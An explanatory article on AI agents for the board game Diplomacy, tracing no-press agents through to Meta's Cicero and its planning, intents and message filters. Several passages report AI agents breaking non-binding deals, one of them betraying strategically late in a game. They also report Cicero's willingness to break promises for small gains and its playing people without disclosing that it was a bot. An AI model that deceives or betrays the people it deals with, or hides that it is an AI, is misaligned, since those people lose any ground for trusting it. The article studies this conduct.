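# No-press and full-press Diplomacy, and why negotiation made Meta's Cicero a milestone

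## The game with and without messages

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan Calhamer devised it in 1954 and published it in 1959. Before every turn, players bargain over who will help whom, and nothing obliges them to keep their word. Enthusiasts also play a silent form with no messages. AI agents that learn from data started with the silent form in 2019 and reached expert level at it by 2022. In November 2022, Meta presented Cicero, the first agent to reach human-level results in the negotiated game. The order of these results suggests that negotiation was harder for AI to master than silent play.

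### A fight over Burgundy

Each player runs one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces of land and sea, and 34 of them are supply centres, each of which sustains one army or fleet. Russia starts with four centres and four units, and every other power starts with three of each. The remaining 12 centres start without an owner. A game year has a spring turn and a fall turn. After the fall turn, powers that have gained centres may build units, and powers that have lost them must disband some. A player who controls 18 centres wins. Most games end before anyone does, because the survivors may agree to a draw, as they did in about 60% of the human games used in *No Press Diplomacy* by Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019).

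A unit can hold its province, move to an adjacent one, or support another unit, adding strength to that unit's move or defence. The supported unit may belong to another power. A fleet at sea can also convoy an army from one coast to another. According to Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the official rulebook, the only element of chance is the draw for countries at the start. All units have the same strength, and a province holds only one unit, so one unit against another ends in a standoff unless one of them has support. All seven players write their orders in secret and reveal them together.

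Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, show how these rules interlock with a small contest over Burgundy, an empty province between France and Germany. France orders its army in Paris to move there. If Germany sends its army from Munich to the same place, the two bounce and neither gets in. France can insist by ordering its army in Marseille to support the move, which makes it two against one. But an attack on a supporting unit cuts its support, even when the attack itself fails, and Italy has an army in Piedmont, next to Marseille. With France's orders fixed, the result depends on what the other two do:

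| Germany's army in Munich | Italy's army in Piedmont | Result in Burgundy |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | France enters unopposed |
| Holds | Attacks Marseille | France enters unopposed |
| Moves to Burgundy | Holds | France enters, two against one |
| Moves to Burgundy | Attacks Marseille | Standoff, one against one |

Only the last combination keeps France out. Before anyone writes orders, Germany and Italy have to agree on the two moves and the turn in which to make them, and Germany has to give Italy a reason to take part. This is difficult because Italy's army will not get into Marseille, where it meets a defender of equal strength, and an empty Burgundy matters more to Germany. Germany will probably have to offer something for later, such as a promise to stay out of Tyrolia, the province between them.

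They would also benefit from keeping the plan secret from France. If France knew, it could swap its two armies' roles and send Marseille into Burgundy with support from Paris, which nobody is attacking. France would win Burgundy by two to one, but Italy would move into the vacated Marseille.

Germany and Italy also have to believe each other. The rules let players say anything during negotiations, and no agreement binds them, not even a written one. Germany cannot check Italy's orders before committing its own. If Italy stays at home, a French army ends the turn next to Munich, and if Germany does, Italy has antagonized France for nothing. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, meaning that they aren't binding and don't directly affect payoffs. They can still change what happens, because Germany and Italy may both want France contained and need only some assurance that the other will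 act this turn.

### What silent players can still tell each other

Full-press Diplomacy is the standard game, with free, private negotiation in natural language before each turn. Cicero played this form, in what Meta AI described as private, one-to-one conversations. General-purpose language models can now play it without special training, using a test harness that Duffy, Paech and colleagues describe in *Democratizing Diplomacy*. In public press, every message goes to the whole table, so France would read the plan for Marseille at the same time as Italy. In no-press, players cannot send messages and can signal only through their orders. All of these forms use the same map, units and combat rules.

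Orders carry a fair amount of information, since everyone sees them after each turn. Supporting another power's unit is an offer of friendship, and supporting its attack on a third power suggests an alliance. France can order its armies in Paris and Marseille into Burgundy so that they bounce and the province stays empty. This shows Germany that France wants Burgundy left empty. Players can also signal with impossible orders. Paquette and colleagues describe players who propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit can enter. Russia might order its army in St Petersburg to support a move from Paris to London. Neither St Petersburg nor Paris borders London, but France can work out that Russia wants it to attack England. These signals depend on the house rules, because some games accept invalid orders without carrying them out and others reject them.

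Signals of this kind have serious drawbacks. A unit given an illegal order holds, so its owner gives up that unit's move to send a message. The meaning is often unclear. A player may read a friendly support as a promise of the same support next turn, and resent its absence. Everyone sees the signal, including the player it is directed against. The worst problem is timing, because orders become visible only after the turn they belong to, and the Burgundy plan needs two moves on the same turn. Without messages, Italy can only guess that Germany is about to do its half.

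If messages help with this sort of coordination, they should change how people use support. Paquette and colleagues looked for this effect in their collection of human games. They measured the share of all support orders that went to foreign units, and the share of those foreign supports that were "effective", meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without them.

| Form of the game | Games in the collection | Support orders given to foreign units | Share of those that proved decisive |
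|---|---|---|---|
| No-press | 33,279 | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| Public press | 1,290 | 11.8% | 12.1% |
| Full-press | 105,266 | 14.4% | 23.6% |

Silent players support other powers' units about as often as talking players do, but their support decides the outcome only a third as often. Multiplying the two columns shows that decisive foreign support makes up about 1.1% of all support orders in silent games and 3.4% in full-press ones. Public messages produce only part of this increase, which fits the Burgundy case, where a plan is much less effective once the victim has read it. Paquette and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with earlier findings that cheap talk promotes cooperation where interests align.

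That reading is plausible, but players chose which form of the game to play, and those who like silent games may differ in skill or patience from those who like to bargain. The collection leaves out the messages themselves, so it cannot show that any particular decisive support followed from a conversation. The public-press row also rests on a small number of games. The measure probably exaggerates the contrast, too, because silent players use support orders as greetings, and each greeting counts as a foreign support that decided nothing. Some of the gap may therefore come from silent players using support orders to signal, and less of it from plans that failed because players could not talk.

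### Negotiation without natural language

A full-press player has to find a deal worth making, judge whether the other side will keep it, and do both while negotiating with people in ordinary language. For decades, programs attempted to find and judge deals without negotiating in ordinary language.

Hobbyists built the Diplomacy AI Development Environment, or DAIDE, which gives programs a formal language in 14 levels, numbered from 0 to 130. Level 0 is no-press. At level 10 a program can propose peace, or an alliance against named powers. Level 20 adds proposals for particular orders, and level 30 lets a program combine several proposals into a package. The German–Italian plan would need such a package, since either half is useless alone. A level 50 example in the specification proposes that either Paris moves to Picardy, or Paris and Munich both move to Burgundy in an arranged standoff.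 Higher levels cover questions, conditional offers and explanations. At level 80 a program can ask another to explain moves that contradict an earlier message, and the permitted replies include "I'm sorry".

Having a language did not make programs good at bargaining. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an annual contest for negotiating software, ran Diplomacy events in 2017 and 2018. Entrants wrote only the negotiating part of an agent, which worked with a ready-made program that chose the orders. Dave de Jonge and the other organisers reported that no entry from either year significantly improved on a baseline agent that did not negotiate. Their experiments also indicated that coordination benefits players in Diplomacy, so the problem seems to have been the entrants' negotiating software.

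DeepMind's researchers had more success in December 2022, two weeks after Cicero appeared. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) took agents that already played no-press well and let them make formal contracts restricting both parties' orders for the coming turn. In one version, the only contract available was peace, under which neither side would attack the other's units or centres or help anyone else to do so. In the other, a contract fixed every order that both sides would give. The agents simulated the next turn with and without a deal, and looked for deals that balanced the two parties' gains over what each could expect with no agreement.

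When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.49 times as often as silent ones if the contracts fully specified orders, and up to 56% more often if they only promised peace. Both kinds of agent chose their orders by the same method and differed only in whether they could make deals, so this is a controlled comparison, which the human records cannot provide. The result still covers only programs bargaining with copies of themselves, which judge positions in the same way, whereas people do not.

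Then the researchers made the contracts breakable, as the real rules require. Agents that agreed to deals and ignored them beat the honest negotiators. A more calculating type, which chose its best move on the assumption that its partner would comply, won two or three times as often as the honest negotiators. Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. In the milder one, agents stopped dealing with anyone who had broken a contract. In the harsher one, called sanctioning, the injured agent chose orders to maximise its own estimated chance of winning minus the offender's. Bachrach and Kramár (2022) call this "an opponent with a grudge" in their summary for general readers, *AI for the board game Diplomacy*. When most of the players were sanctioners, agents that habitually broke contracts won less often than those that kept them.

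The last experiment used a cheating agent that could adapt. It kept every contract until the immediate gain from betrayal was large enough and the other players' power to retaliate was small enough, with both thresholds tuned for play against six sanctioners. The tuned agent honoured 99.7% to 99.8% of its contracts. With peace contracts, it betrayed others on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns, and it won 53% of the games in which it broke a contract. Overall, it won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioners, or 1.0% more with fully specified orders. Kramár and colleagues remark that human players, too, sometimes keep their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game. They also acknowledge that the arrangement is not quite stable, because punishing others puts a sanctioner at a disadvantage and it may do better by stopping.

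Negotiation can help players a great deal even without natural language, and trust is a problem even between programs whose promises have an exact meaning. In full-press Diplomacy, negotiation and trust also involve human partners and free text.

### How a program learns to play

Research on both forms of the game uses the machine-learning terms "policy" and "value function". A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each position. Under one policy, France might move its army from Paris to Burgundy with support from Marseille half the time and do something else otherwise. Some randomness is useful when everyone moves at once, because an opponent who is certain of the supported move can prepare to cut the support. A value function is a learned estimate of each player's final score from a given position. DeepMind's negotiating agents used one to compare the positions that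 a deal might lead to.

An imitation policy learns to predict what human players do. DipNet, the agent that Paquette and colleagues trained on their collection, began as an imitation policy. A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given set of opponents' policies. If Germany always contests Burgundy and Italy never moves from Piedmont, France's best response may well include the support from Marseille. But Anthony and colleagues warn that a best response can be arbitrarily bad against opponents it was not computed for. In self-play, an agent improves by playing against copies of itself.

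Self-play has an unusually strong justification in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in chess. Write u(π, σ) for the first player's average score when that player uses policy π and the opponent uses σ. Every finite game of this kind has a value v for which

max over π of min over σ of u(π, σ) = min over σ of max over π of u(π, σ) = v.

In words, the first player has a policy that earns at least v on average against any opponent, and the second has one that concedes at most v on average. Two such policies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. Some forms of self-play approach such an equilibrium. In fictitious play, for example, each side repeatedly computes a best response to the average of everything the other has played so far, and those averages converge to an equilibrium. The averaging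 matters because players who respond only to the opponent's latest policy can cycle, as when players of rock-paper-scissors switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

An agent that reaches such an equilibrium does not need to know anything about its opponent. If it plays each side equally often, it will not lose on average to any human or machine. This guarantee does not hold with seven players.

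## How agents learned to play with people in silence

In a seven-player game, an agent has to do well with whichever six players it meets. It needs strong moves, but many of those work only if another player's orders match, so it also has to play in ways the others expect. An agent that copies people does this but repeats their mistakes, while one trained by self-play may settle into habits that no human shares. The no-press agents of 2019 to 2022 were successive attempts to combine strong play with moves that fit human expectations.

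Researchers usually test an agent by putting one copy of it in a game with six copies of another. A win scores 100%, and the survivors share that score in a draw, so seven equally strong players would average 14.3% each. That is the baseline for all the seven-player scores below. DeepMind divided draws equally among the survivors, while Meta's researchers mostly divided them in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each player held, so scores from different papers are only roughly comparable.

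### From rules to imitation

Before 2019, the best programs followed hand-written rules. Dumbbot gives each province a value, ranks possible orders by those values, and uses other rules to coordinate its units. Albert, the strongest of these programs, estimates each order's chance of success and forms alliances even without messages.

DipNet replaced the rules with imitation of 156,468 human games that Paquette and colleagues had collected. The network receives the current board and the orders from the last movement turn, which help it infer who is allied with whom. It then writes orders one unit at a time, so each order can take account of the earlier ones. This matters for support orders, which are useless unless they match the move they are meant to help. Given the correct preceding orders, DipNet predicted 61.3% of human players' unit orders, but it got a power's complete set right only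 23.5% of the time.

DipNet beat the rule-based programs. A single DipNet won 75% of its games against six Dumbbots and 29% against six Alberts. A single Albert playing six DipNets won 6% of its games and lost all its centres in 81%.

Paquette and colleagues then trained DipNet through self-play, with rewards for gaining centres and for the final result, but this brought little improvement. On TrueSkill, a rating system for games with many players, the self-play version scored 27.4, the original 28.1 and Albert 24.5. The self-play version did better in direct matches, winning 14.0% of its games against six originals, while a lone original won 6.2% against six self-play agents. But it cooperated less effectively. It gave more of its support orders to foreign units, and only 5.3% of those orders decided an outcome, down from 10.2% for the original.

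### DeepMind's sampled best responses

Improving on imitation is hard partly because there are so many possible moves. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, and DeepMind's researchers estimated that the seven players together have between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders per turn. No program can compute an exact best response in a game of that size. Anthony and colleagues approximated one with a method they named Sampled Best Response. For France, it works like this:

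1. Draw a limited number of candidate actions from a policy. One might send Paris to Burgundy alone, and another might add support from Marseille.
2. Draw several sets of orders for the other six powers from a policy that represents the opponents.
3. Combine each candidate with each set of opponents' orders, apply the rules, and use a value network to estimate France's prospects in the resulting position.
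4. Average the estimates for each candidate and play the one with the highest average.

In symbols, the estimated value of candidate c in position s is

Q(c) = (1/B) × [V(T(s, c, b₁)) + … + V(T(s, c, b_B))],

where b₁ to b_B are the sampled sets of opponents' orders, T gives the next position and V is the value network. If Germany contests Burgundy in most of the samples, the supported move will probably come out ahead. Every candidate faces the same samples, so a lucky draw of opponents cannot favour one over another. The method looks only one turn ahead, and it cannot find a good action that the candidate policy never suggests.

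Policy iteration uses these single choices to train the agents. It starts with networks that imitate people. The agents play many games in which Sampled Best Response picks every action. A policy network then learns to predict the picks, a value network learns to predict the results, and the new networks guide the next round of games.

DeepMind's strongest method, FPPI-2 (short for "fictitious play policy iteration"), drew the opponents' orders from a randomly chosen earlier version of the network to avoid the cycling that comes from responding only to the latest policy. All six opponents came from the same version, which preserved any coordination among them. Throughout training, half of the candidate actions came from the original human-imitation policy, so human moves remained available.

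One FPPI-2 agent scored 19.4% against six DipNets, while one DipNet scored 0.8% against six FPPI-2 agents. An equal share among seven players is about 14.3%, so FPPI-2's lead was small for an agent that did so well in the reverse matchup. A lone agent's result depends on how the other six play, and FPPI-2 seems to have made only limited use of DipNet's habits. A related method, FPPI-1, scored 26.4% against six DipNets but only 4.5% against six FPPI-2 agents. The agent that did best among other trained agents, FPPI-2, was therefore outscored by FPPI-1 among DipNets, which imitate human players.

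The new agents also had weaknesses that an opponent could learn to exploit. Anthony and colleagues built exploiters aimed at particular agents, and the strongest won 48% of their games against six copies of the target. They did not test the agents against people, and they left human-level no-press play as an open question.

### SearchBot and DORA

Meta's researchers, then at Facebook AI Research, answered that question within months. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) presented SearchBot, which plans afresh on every turn of a real game. It starts from an imitation policy trained on players with above-average ratings. It lists the most likely actions for each power, then simulates the turn hundreds or thousands of times using regret matching. After each simulation, it calculates how much better each alternative would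 have done for each power, and makes the better alternatives more likely in later simulations. The result approximates an equilibrium for the current turn, assuming that everyone plays like the imitation policy afterwards.

In 116 anonymous games on the website webdiplomacy.net, SearchBot averaged a score of 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, and ranked 17th of 901 no-press players. Gray and colleagues also invited the top two finishers from the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to play alone against six copies of a bot and look for weaknesses. The experts averaged 39.1% against DipNets and 5.7% against SearchBots, over 35 games each.

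SearchBot took both its list of actions and its forecast of later turns from human data. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained SearchBot's successor, DORA, entirely by self-play, using a similar search on each turn but no human data. To find new actions without human examples, DORA changed the orders of a few neighbouring units in a promising action and kept the change if it did better.

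In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck. This was superhuman play, in a setting where the zero-sum guarantee for self-play applies. With seven players, one DORA scored 11.0%, less than an equal one-seventh share, against six SearchBots, which had learned from people. One SearchBot did far worse against six DORAs, scoring 1.1%.

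Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the many ways players can coordinate. Two allies attacking a third player must settle which of them moves and which supports. Either arrangement works, but only if both allies follow it. An agent trained on one arrangement will fail among players who use the other, however well it calculates.

A second training run, which differed from the first only in its random starting point, supports this explanation. A lone agent from either run scored only 3% to 8% against six from the other. The two runs' agents should have played well together if DORA had found the correct conventions and human ones were simply inferior. Starting from human data also helped. A version that kept using the human policy to generate candidate actions during training scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, but only 3.2% against six DORAs.

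### Putting a price on unusual moves

If human conventions are one workable set among many, an agent that has to play with people needs some reason to stay near them while it looks for better moves. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, provided one with piKL, a planning method that Cicero later used as well. Each simulated player maximises

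expected value − λ × KL(π‖τ).

Here π is the player's policy and τ is the anchor policy, an imitation policy that represents normal human play. KL(π‖τ) is the KL divergence, the average under π of log(π(a)/τ(a)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more weight on actions that people rarely choose. λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human play.

Suppose for a moment that the other players' policies are fixed, and let Q(a) be the average value of action a. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot help, so Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for every action. Solving for π gives

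π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

Take a position with two possible actions. People choose the usual one 90% of the time, and it has a value of 0.20. They choose the rare one 10% of the time, though it is better, at 0.30. The formula multiplies the rare action's odds by exp(0.10/λ):

| λ | Multiplier on the rare action's odds | Probability of the rare action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 23% |
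| 0.01 | about 22,000 | over 99.9% |

At λ = 1 the player hardly departs from human habit, and at λ = 0.01 it almost always takes the better action. The two actions are equally likely when the rare one is better by λ × log 9, or about 2.2λ. The required advantage grows logarithmically, so it rises slowly as actions get rarer. An action that people choose once in a million times needs an advantage of only about 14λ to be as likely as one they nearly always choose.

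In a real game the other players are planning too, so their policies are not fixed. piKL therefore repeats the calculation many times. Each time, all seven simulated players draw actions from their current policies, update their average values and apply a version of the formula.

Jacob and colleagues measured how often piKL's orders matched human orders in 226 no-press games, and how well it scored against six imitation agents. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders. With λ = 0.001, piKL beat unanchored search by roughly 5% on score and 6% on prediction. A small pull towards human play made the agent slightly stronger, at least against opponents modelled on people.

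### Diplodocus among human players

With a single λ, the planner models all players as equally attached to normal play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) replaced it with a range of values in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, and named the method DiL-piKL (for "distributional lambda"). Each time the planner simulates a player, it picks λ at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Some simulated players therefore play much like the average human, while others choose moves close to the best available.

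The agent itself plays with λ = 0.0001. It has to predict people but doesn't have to share their errors, and the other players don't know which type it is. An agent that played a pure best response to the imitation policy would expect too many mistakes, because that policy blunders more than real people do. On the first turn, the range of λ is higher and the agent plays with λ = 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and human-like.

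Diplodocus, the resulting agent, learned through self-play much as DORA did, but with DiL-piKL as its planner and a fixed human anchor. Of its two versions, Diplodocus-High trained with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low trained with 0.0001 and 0.1.

Both entered a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Every game had six humans and one bot. The players knew that a bot was present but not which power it controlled. The organisers paid them by the hour, so that nobody had a financial reason to collude. Four agents played 50 games each:

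| Agent | Training | Average score (± standard error) | Elo rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play anchored to human play, higher λ | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play anchored to human play, wider range of λ | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to the imitation policy | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The Elo ranking covers participants with at least five games and adjusts for opponents' strength and the power each player drew. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the error margins are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than BRBot. The contractor running the tournament also ended about the first 80 games earlier than the rules specified. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three standard errors, which makes it much harder to attribute to chance.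 In separate games among a mixed population of bots, the Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%, with error margins of about one point.

Three expert players also reviewed tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, and all three picked one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. This is more direct evidence than a score of how well the agents play with people, though it rests on three people's judgement.

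With λ as low as 0.0001, Diplodocus's own choices were almost free of the anchor, and it did not always play like a careful human. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how the bot repeatedly played Germany, traditionally an army power, mainly with fleets. In one game it entered an Austrian home centre early, which silent players often take as an act of war. One human opponent adopted some of its ideas and found that they helped him keep up with the bot for much of a tournament.

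### A language model that plays in silence

Later work tried to get similar strength with less training. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a general language model to read a text description of the board and choose orders one unit at a time. DipNet generated the practice games, piKL estimated the value of the actions while anchored to DipNet, and training moved the language model towards piKL's policy. In no-press games among a population of bots, DipLLM averaged 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%, with neither using search. Xu and colleagues estimated, from Cicero's use of computing hardware, that DipLLM trained on 1.5% as much data. DipLLM also scored above par against six Cicero agents that did use search. It had no human opponents, so how well it plays with people is untested.

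Most of the gain depended on combining fine-tuning with choosing orders unit by unit. Against six DipNets, the language model scored 29.4% with both, 9.9% when it chose orders unit by unit without fine-tuning, and 0.8% when it was fine-tuned but chose all its orders at once.

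## How Cicero turned plans into messages

Meta's researchers combined a planner like Diplodocus, which could plan around human habits but not write messages, with a language model trained on Diplomacy conversations. On its own, the language model had no plan, so its messages might promise moves that the agent wasn't going to make or that the rules don't allow. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues call the link between the two systems an intent, a set of planned actions for the sender and the recipient of a message. Cicero's planner chooses the intent, and a language model puts it into words.

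### Predicting the other players

Cicero's planning starts from an imitation policy that takes both the board and the conversation as input. On its own, this policy is easily misled by false messages. In the supplement to the same paper, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) describe a position in which the policy assigned a 94% probability to England convoying an army to Norway. Russia then wrote, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had agreed to nothing, but the policy now assigned an 85% probability to a convoy to Belgium. In human games, people rarely send such thanks without a real agreement, and the policy had learned to associate the two.

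Cicero uses the imitation policy only as the anchor for piKL, which also weighs each action's value. If moving to Belgium would leave England worse off, England will probably stay out, whatever Russia writes. Cicero treats possible liars the same way, predicting that players will break their word when they have enough to gain. It has no separate test for deception.

Cicero runs piKL separately with each of the other six players, using only the conversation it has had with that player. In each run, a policy that ignores dialogue supplies orders for the remaining five. The runs are separate because conversations are private. If Cicero ran piKL for all seven players at once, as Diplodocus did, its simulated France would react to plans that Italy and Austria had made in secret.

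These separate predictions leave out deals between the other players. Suppose France will move to Ruhr or Munich with equal probability, and Germany has privately agreed to support whichever move France makes. Separate predictions would have Germany supporting the wrong move half the time. To correct this, Cicero samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders and weights each one by

w(a) = P(a) / [P(a₁) × P(a₂) × …].

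P(a) is the probability of the whole combination under a policy that has learned how players coordinate, and each P(aⱼ) is the probability of one player's orders taken alone. If that policy has learned the French–German pattern perfectly, a matching pair gets a weight of 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 2 and a mismatched pair gets zero.

Cicero then chooses the action a that maximises

expected value + λ × log τ(a), with λ = 0.003.

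Here τ(a) is the probability that a human in Cicero's position would choose action a after the same conversations. This term gives Cicero only a weak reason to act as its messages suggest. Suppose a human would keep a certain promise 90% of the time and break it in one particular way 1% of the time. Cicero will break the promise in that way if doing so raises its expected score by more than 0.003 × log 90, or about 1.35 percentage points, which is small compared with the 14.3% baseline.

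Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues show how a conversation can change the plan. Cicero is playing France and is stuck in a fight with England that both would do better to leave. It proposes a truce that would free England to deal with Russia and France to deal with Italy. They compare three possible replies:

- **England accepts**, and offers to leave the English Channel if France's fleet returns to the North Atlantic. Cicero puts the chance of England's withdrawal at 85%, pulls its fleet back and starts moving armies away from the coast.
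- **England refuses**, because France has fought it all game. Cicero now expects an attack with about 90% probability. It sends its fleet against Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast.
- **England accepts on condition that France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland.** Cicero pulls back the fleet but leaves the armies where they are, because the planner finds that moving them would leave France too exposed.

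The third reply would have been dangerous for a pure imitation policy, since it looks like the start of an ordinary agreement.

### Choosing what to write about

Once it has a plan, Cicero builds an intent for each conversation, which pairs the action it currently plans to play with one for the recipient. For the recipient, it considers only actions that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one, both in the planner's forecast of what the recipient will do and in a model of what people discuss at that point. It picks whichever of these actions is best for itself. Because the forecast gives weight to moves that benefit the recipient, the resulting proposal often benefits both players.

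The intent also covers the next turn or so. To save time, Cicero fills in these later actions with a model that imitates human intents instead of using the planner. The model's inputs are the board and the conversation with that one recipient.

The language model then writes several candidate messages, filters reject the bad ones, and Cicero sends one of the rest. Cicero recomputes its intents whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays the latest plan when negotiation ends. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues illustrate the effect of intents with England's opening moves. If England plans to convoy an army to Belgium, the model writes a message asking France to support the convoy, but if England plans to send the army to Norway, the message offers France support into Belgium.

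Cicero also has to decide when to send a message. A model trained on human timing makes most of these decisions, but the researchers found that imitating the average player would make Cicero too quiet. The top 5% of players by rating sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. The researchers therefore made Cicero try to write to every player on each turn of the first two years, and after that to any player with whom it planned joint action.

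### Learning intents from human messages

The training data came from 125,261 games on webDiplomacy.net. Of these, 40,408 included dialogue, with about 12.9 million messages in total. The messages were not labeled with intents, because players don't write down what they mean to achieve with each one. The orders a player finally gave are an unreliable guide to intent, because the player may have been lying or a later message may have changed the plan.

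The researchers inferred the intents with a separate model, trained to predict players' orders from the board and the conversation using only exchanges that seemed truthful. To find these exchanges, they estimated how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be at the start of the next turn, and removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. To label a message, they gave the model the conversation up to that point, followed by two invented messages in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders. The model then predicted each player's orders, so the label reflected the deal under discussion even if the deal later collapsed.

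The team checked the labels against 194 messages they had marked by hand. For instance, the label for "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" should include an order for the army in Munich to move to Burgundy. A basic version of the model included the right orders 77% of the time. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue raised this to 87%. Adding the invented confirmations raised it to 93%, and adding the restriction to truthful exchanges raised it to 97%.

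With the labels in place, a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, already trained on internet text, learned to predict each human message from the board, the conversation and the intent. In a real game, the planner supplies the intent. Two Diplomacy experts compared this model with simpler versions in 126 situations, before any filtering:

| What the model receives | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
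|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Showing the model the board accounted for most of the gain in accuracy about the game state. Adding intents did more to keep messages consistent with the plan, cutting the share of inconsistent messages from 16.7% to 7.1%. The experts did not know which model wrote each message, but they had co-written the paper and had chosen the situations because they were interesting. "High quality" meant notably better than an average human's message, so 37.3% is a better result than it may appear.

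### Filtering the messages

The first group of filters detects nonsense. The researchers corrupted human messages, for example by changing "Paris" to "Picardy", and trained 16 classifiers to tell altered or machine-written messages from real ones. Together, the classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense in a set of 362 messages. They also rejected 53% of the messages they checked in the league games.

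Another filter estimates whether a message would make Cicero's planned action look less likely to someone reading the conversation. If so, the message probably contradicts the plan. In a test on 1,013 messages, 20 of which contained a contradiction, this filter caught 13 of the 20 (65%) and rejected 24% of the other messages.

The last major filter deals with messages that are accurate but harmful to Cicero, such as one telling a player which of their centres Cicero is about to attack. Cicero predicts how the recipient would respond to each of eight candidate messages and calculates how well its own planned action would then do. If the results differ enough, it discards the three worst messages and picks at random from the rest. Experts compared accepted and rejected messages in 127 scenarios. When they had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time.

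Cicero still sent some messages containing errors. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) includes an exchange in which Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army to Venice and later wrote that it was "not a fan" of the move. Italy pointed out that Cicero had suggested it.

### Self-play without conversations

Cicero's value function came from self-play, but simulating the conversations in all those training games would have taken an enormous amount of computation. The researchers instead used the patterns that conversations create in human players' orders. If Germany attacks Burgundy on the same turns that Italy attacks Marseille, the two have probably been talking, and a model can learn from the orders alone that the moves go together.

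They therefore trained an anchor policy τ on the combined orders of all seven players. With a_i for player i's orders and Q_i for their average value to that player, the planning formula becomes

π(a₁, …, a₇) ∝ τ(a₁, …, a₇) × exp([Q₁(a₁) + … + Q₇(a₇)] / λ).

This favours actions that benefit the players who take them, while preserving the human tendency for certain orders to occur together. With 35 possible actions per player, there are more than 10¹⁰ combinations, so training used a sampled approximation.

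Brown and colleagues compared the resulting value function with one trained by Diplodocus's method, which treats players' choices as independent. Against six agents that coordinated their orders, an agent with the new function scored 55%, and one with the older function scored 47%. The new function was suited to games in which the other players talk to each other, so it did worse in a population of agents that did not coordinate, scoring 22% compared with 26% for the older function.

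### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy.net from 19 August to 13 October 2022, with five minutes for negotiation each turn. It faced 82 different opponents and sent 5,277 messages. Its mean score was 25.8%. The scores in each game sum to 100%, so the other six players had to average about 12.4%. Meta AI's headline result, that Cicero had more than doubled the human average, therefore follows from the 25.8% and adds no further information.

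Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, placing fourth of 46 in the supplement's score table. Among the 19 participants with five or more games, it came second, behind a player who averaged 35.1% over 11 games. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league. The 21 participants in that tournament could each play up to six games and keep their best three results, but only six played five or more.

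"Human-level" therefore means that Cicero did better than most of the people in this league, in a fast form of the game, not that it was better than the best human players. Team member Alexander Miller, posting as MetaAI_Official in a Reddit discussion on 8 December 2022, wrote that the league included both newcomers and players with good tournament records. Specialist-Regret241, a Reddit user who had played against Cicero, wrote that the players varied widely in skill and that none were at the very top of the game, but added in an edit that they had forgotten some of the players.

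The time limit probably helped Cicero. The researchers had first aimed for games with 24-hour turns, but these can last for months, so the team could not have played enough of them. Emily Dinan, another team member, wrote in the same discussion that messages in the slower games are significantly longer and that people would have more time to question the bot's mistakes.

The website told users that it took part in AI research and that some game modes included bots, but nobody told Cicero's opponents in the league games that they were playing against an AI. The researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and they expected people to treat a known bot differently. In earlier silent games, several players had tried to identify the bot so they could attack it. After the experiment, the team informed the participants and asked permission to publish their conversations. No message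 during the games suggested that anyone had recognised Cicero as a bot, although one player voiced a suspicion about one of its accounts in a chat after a game.

### The dispute over honesty

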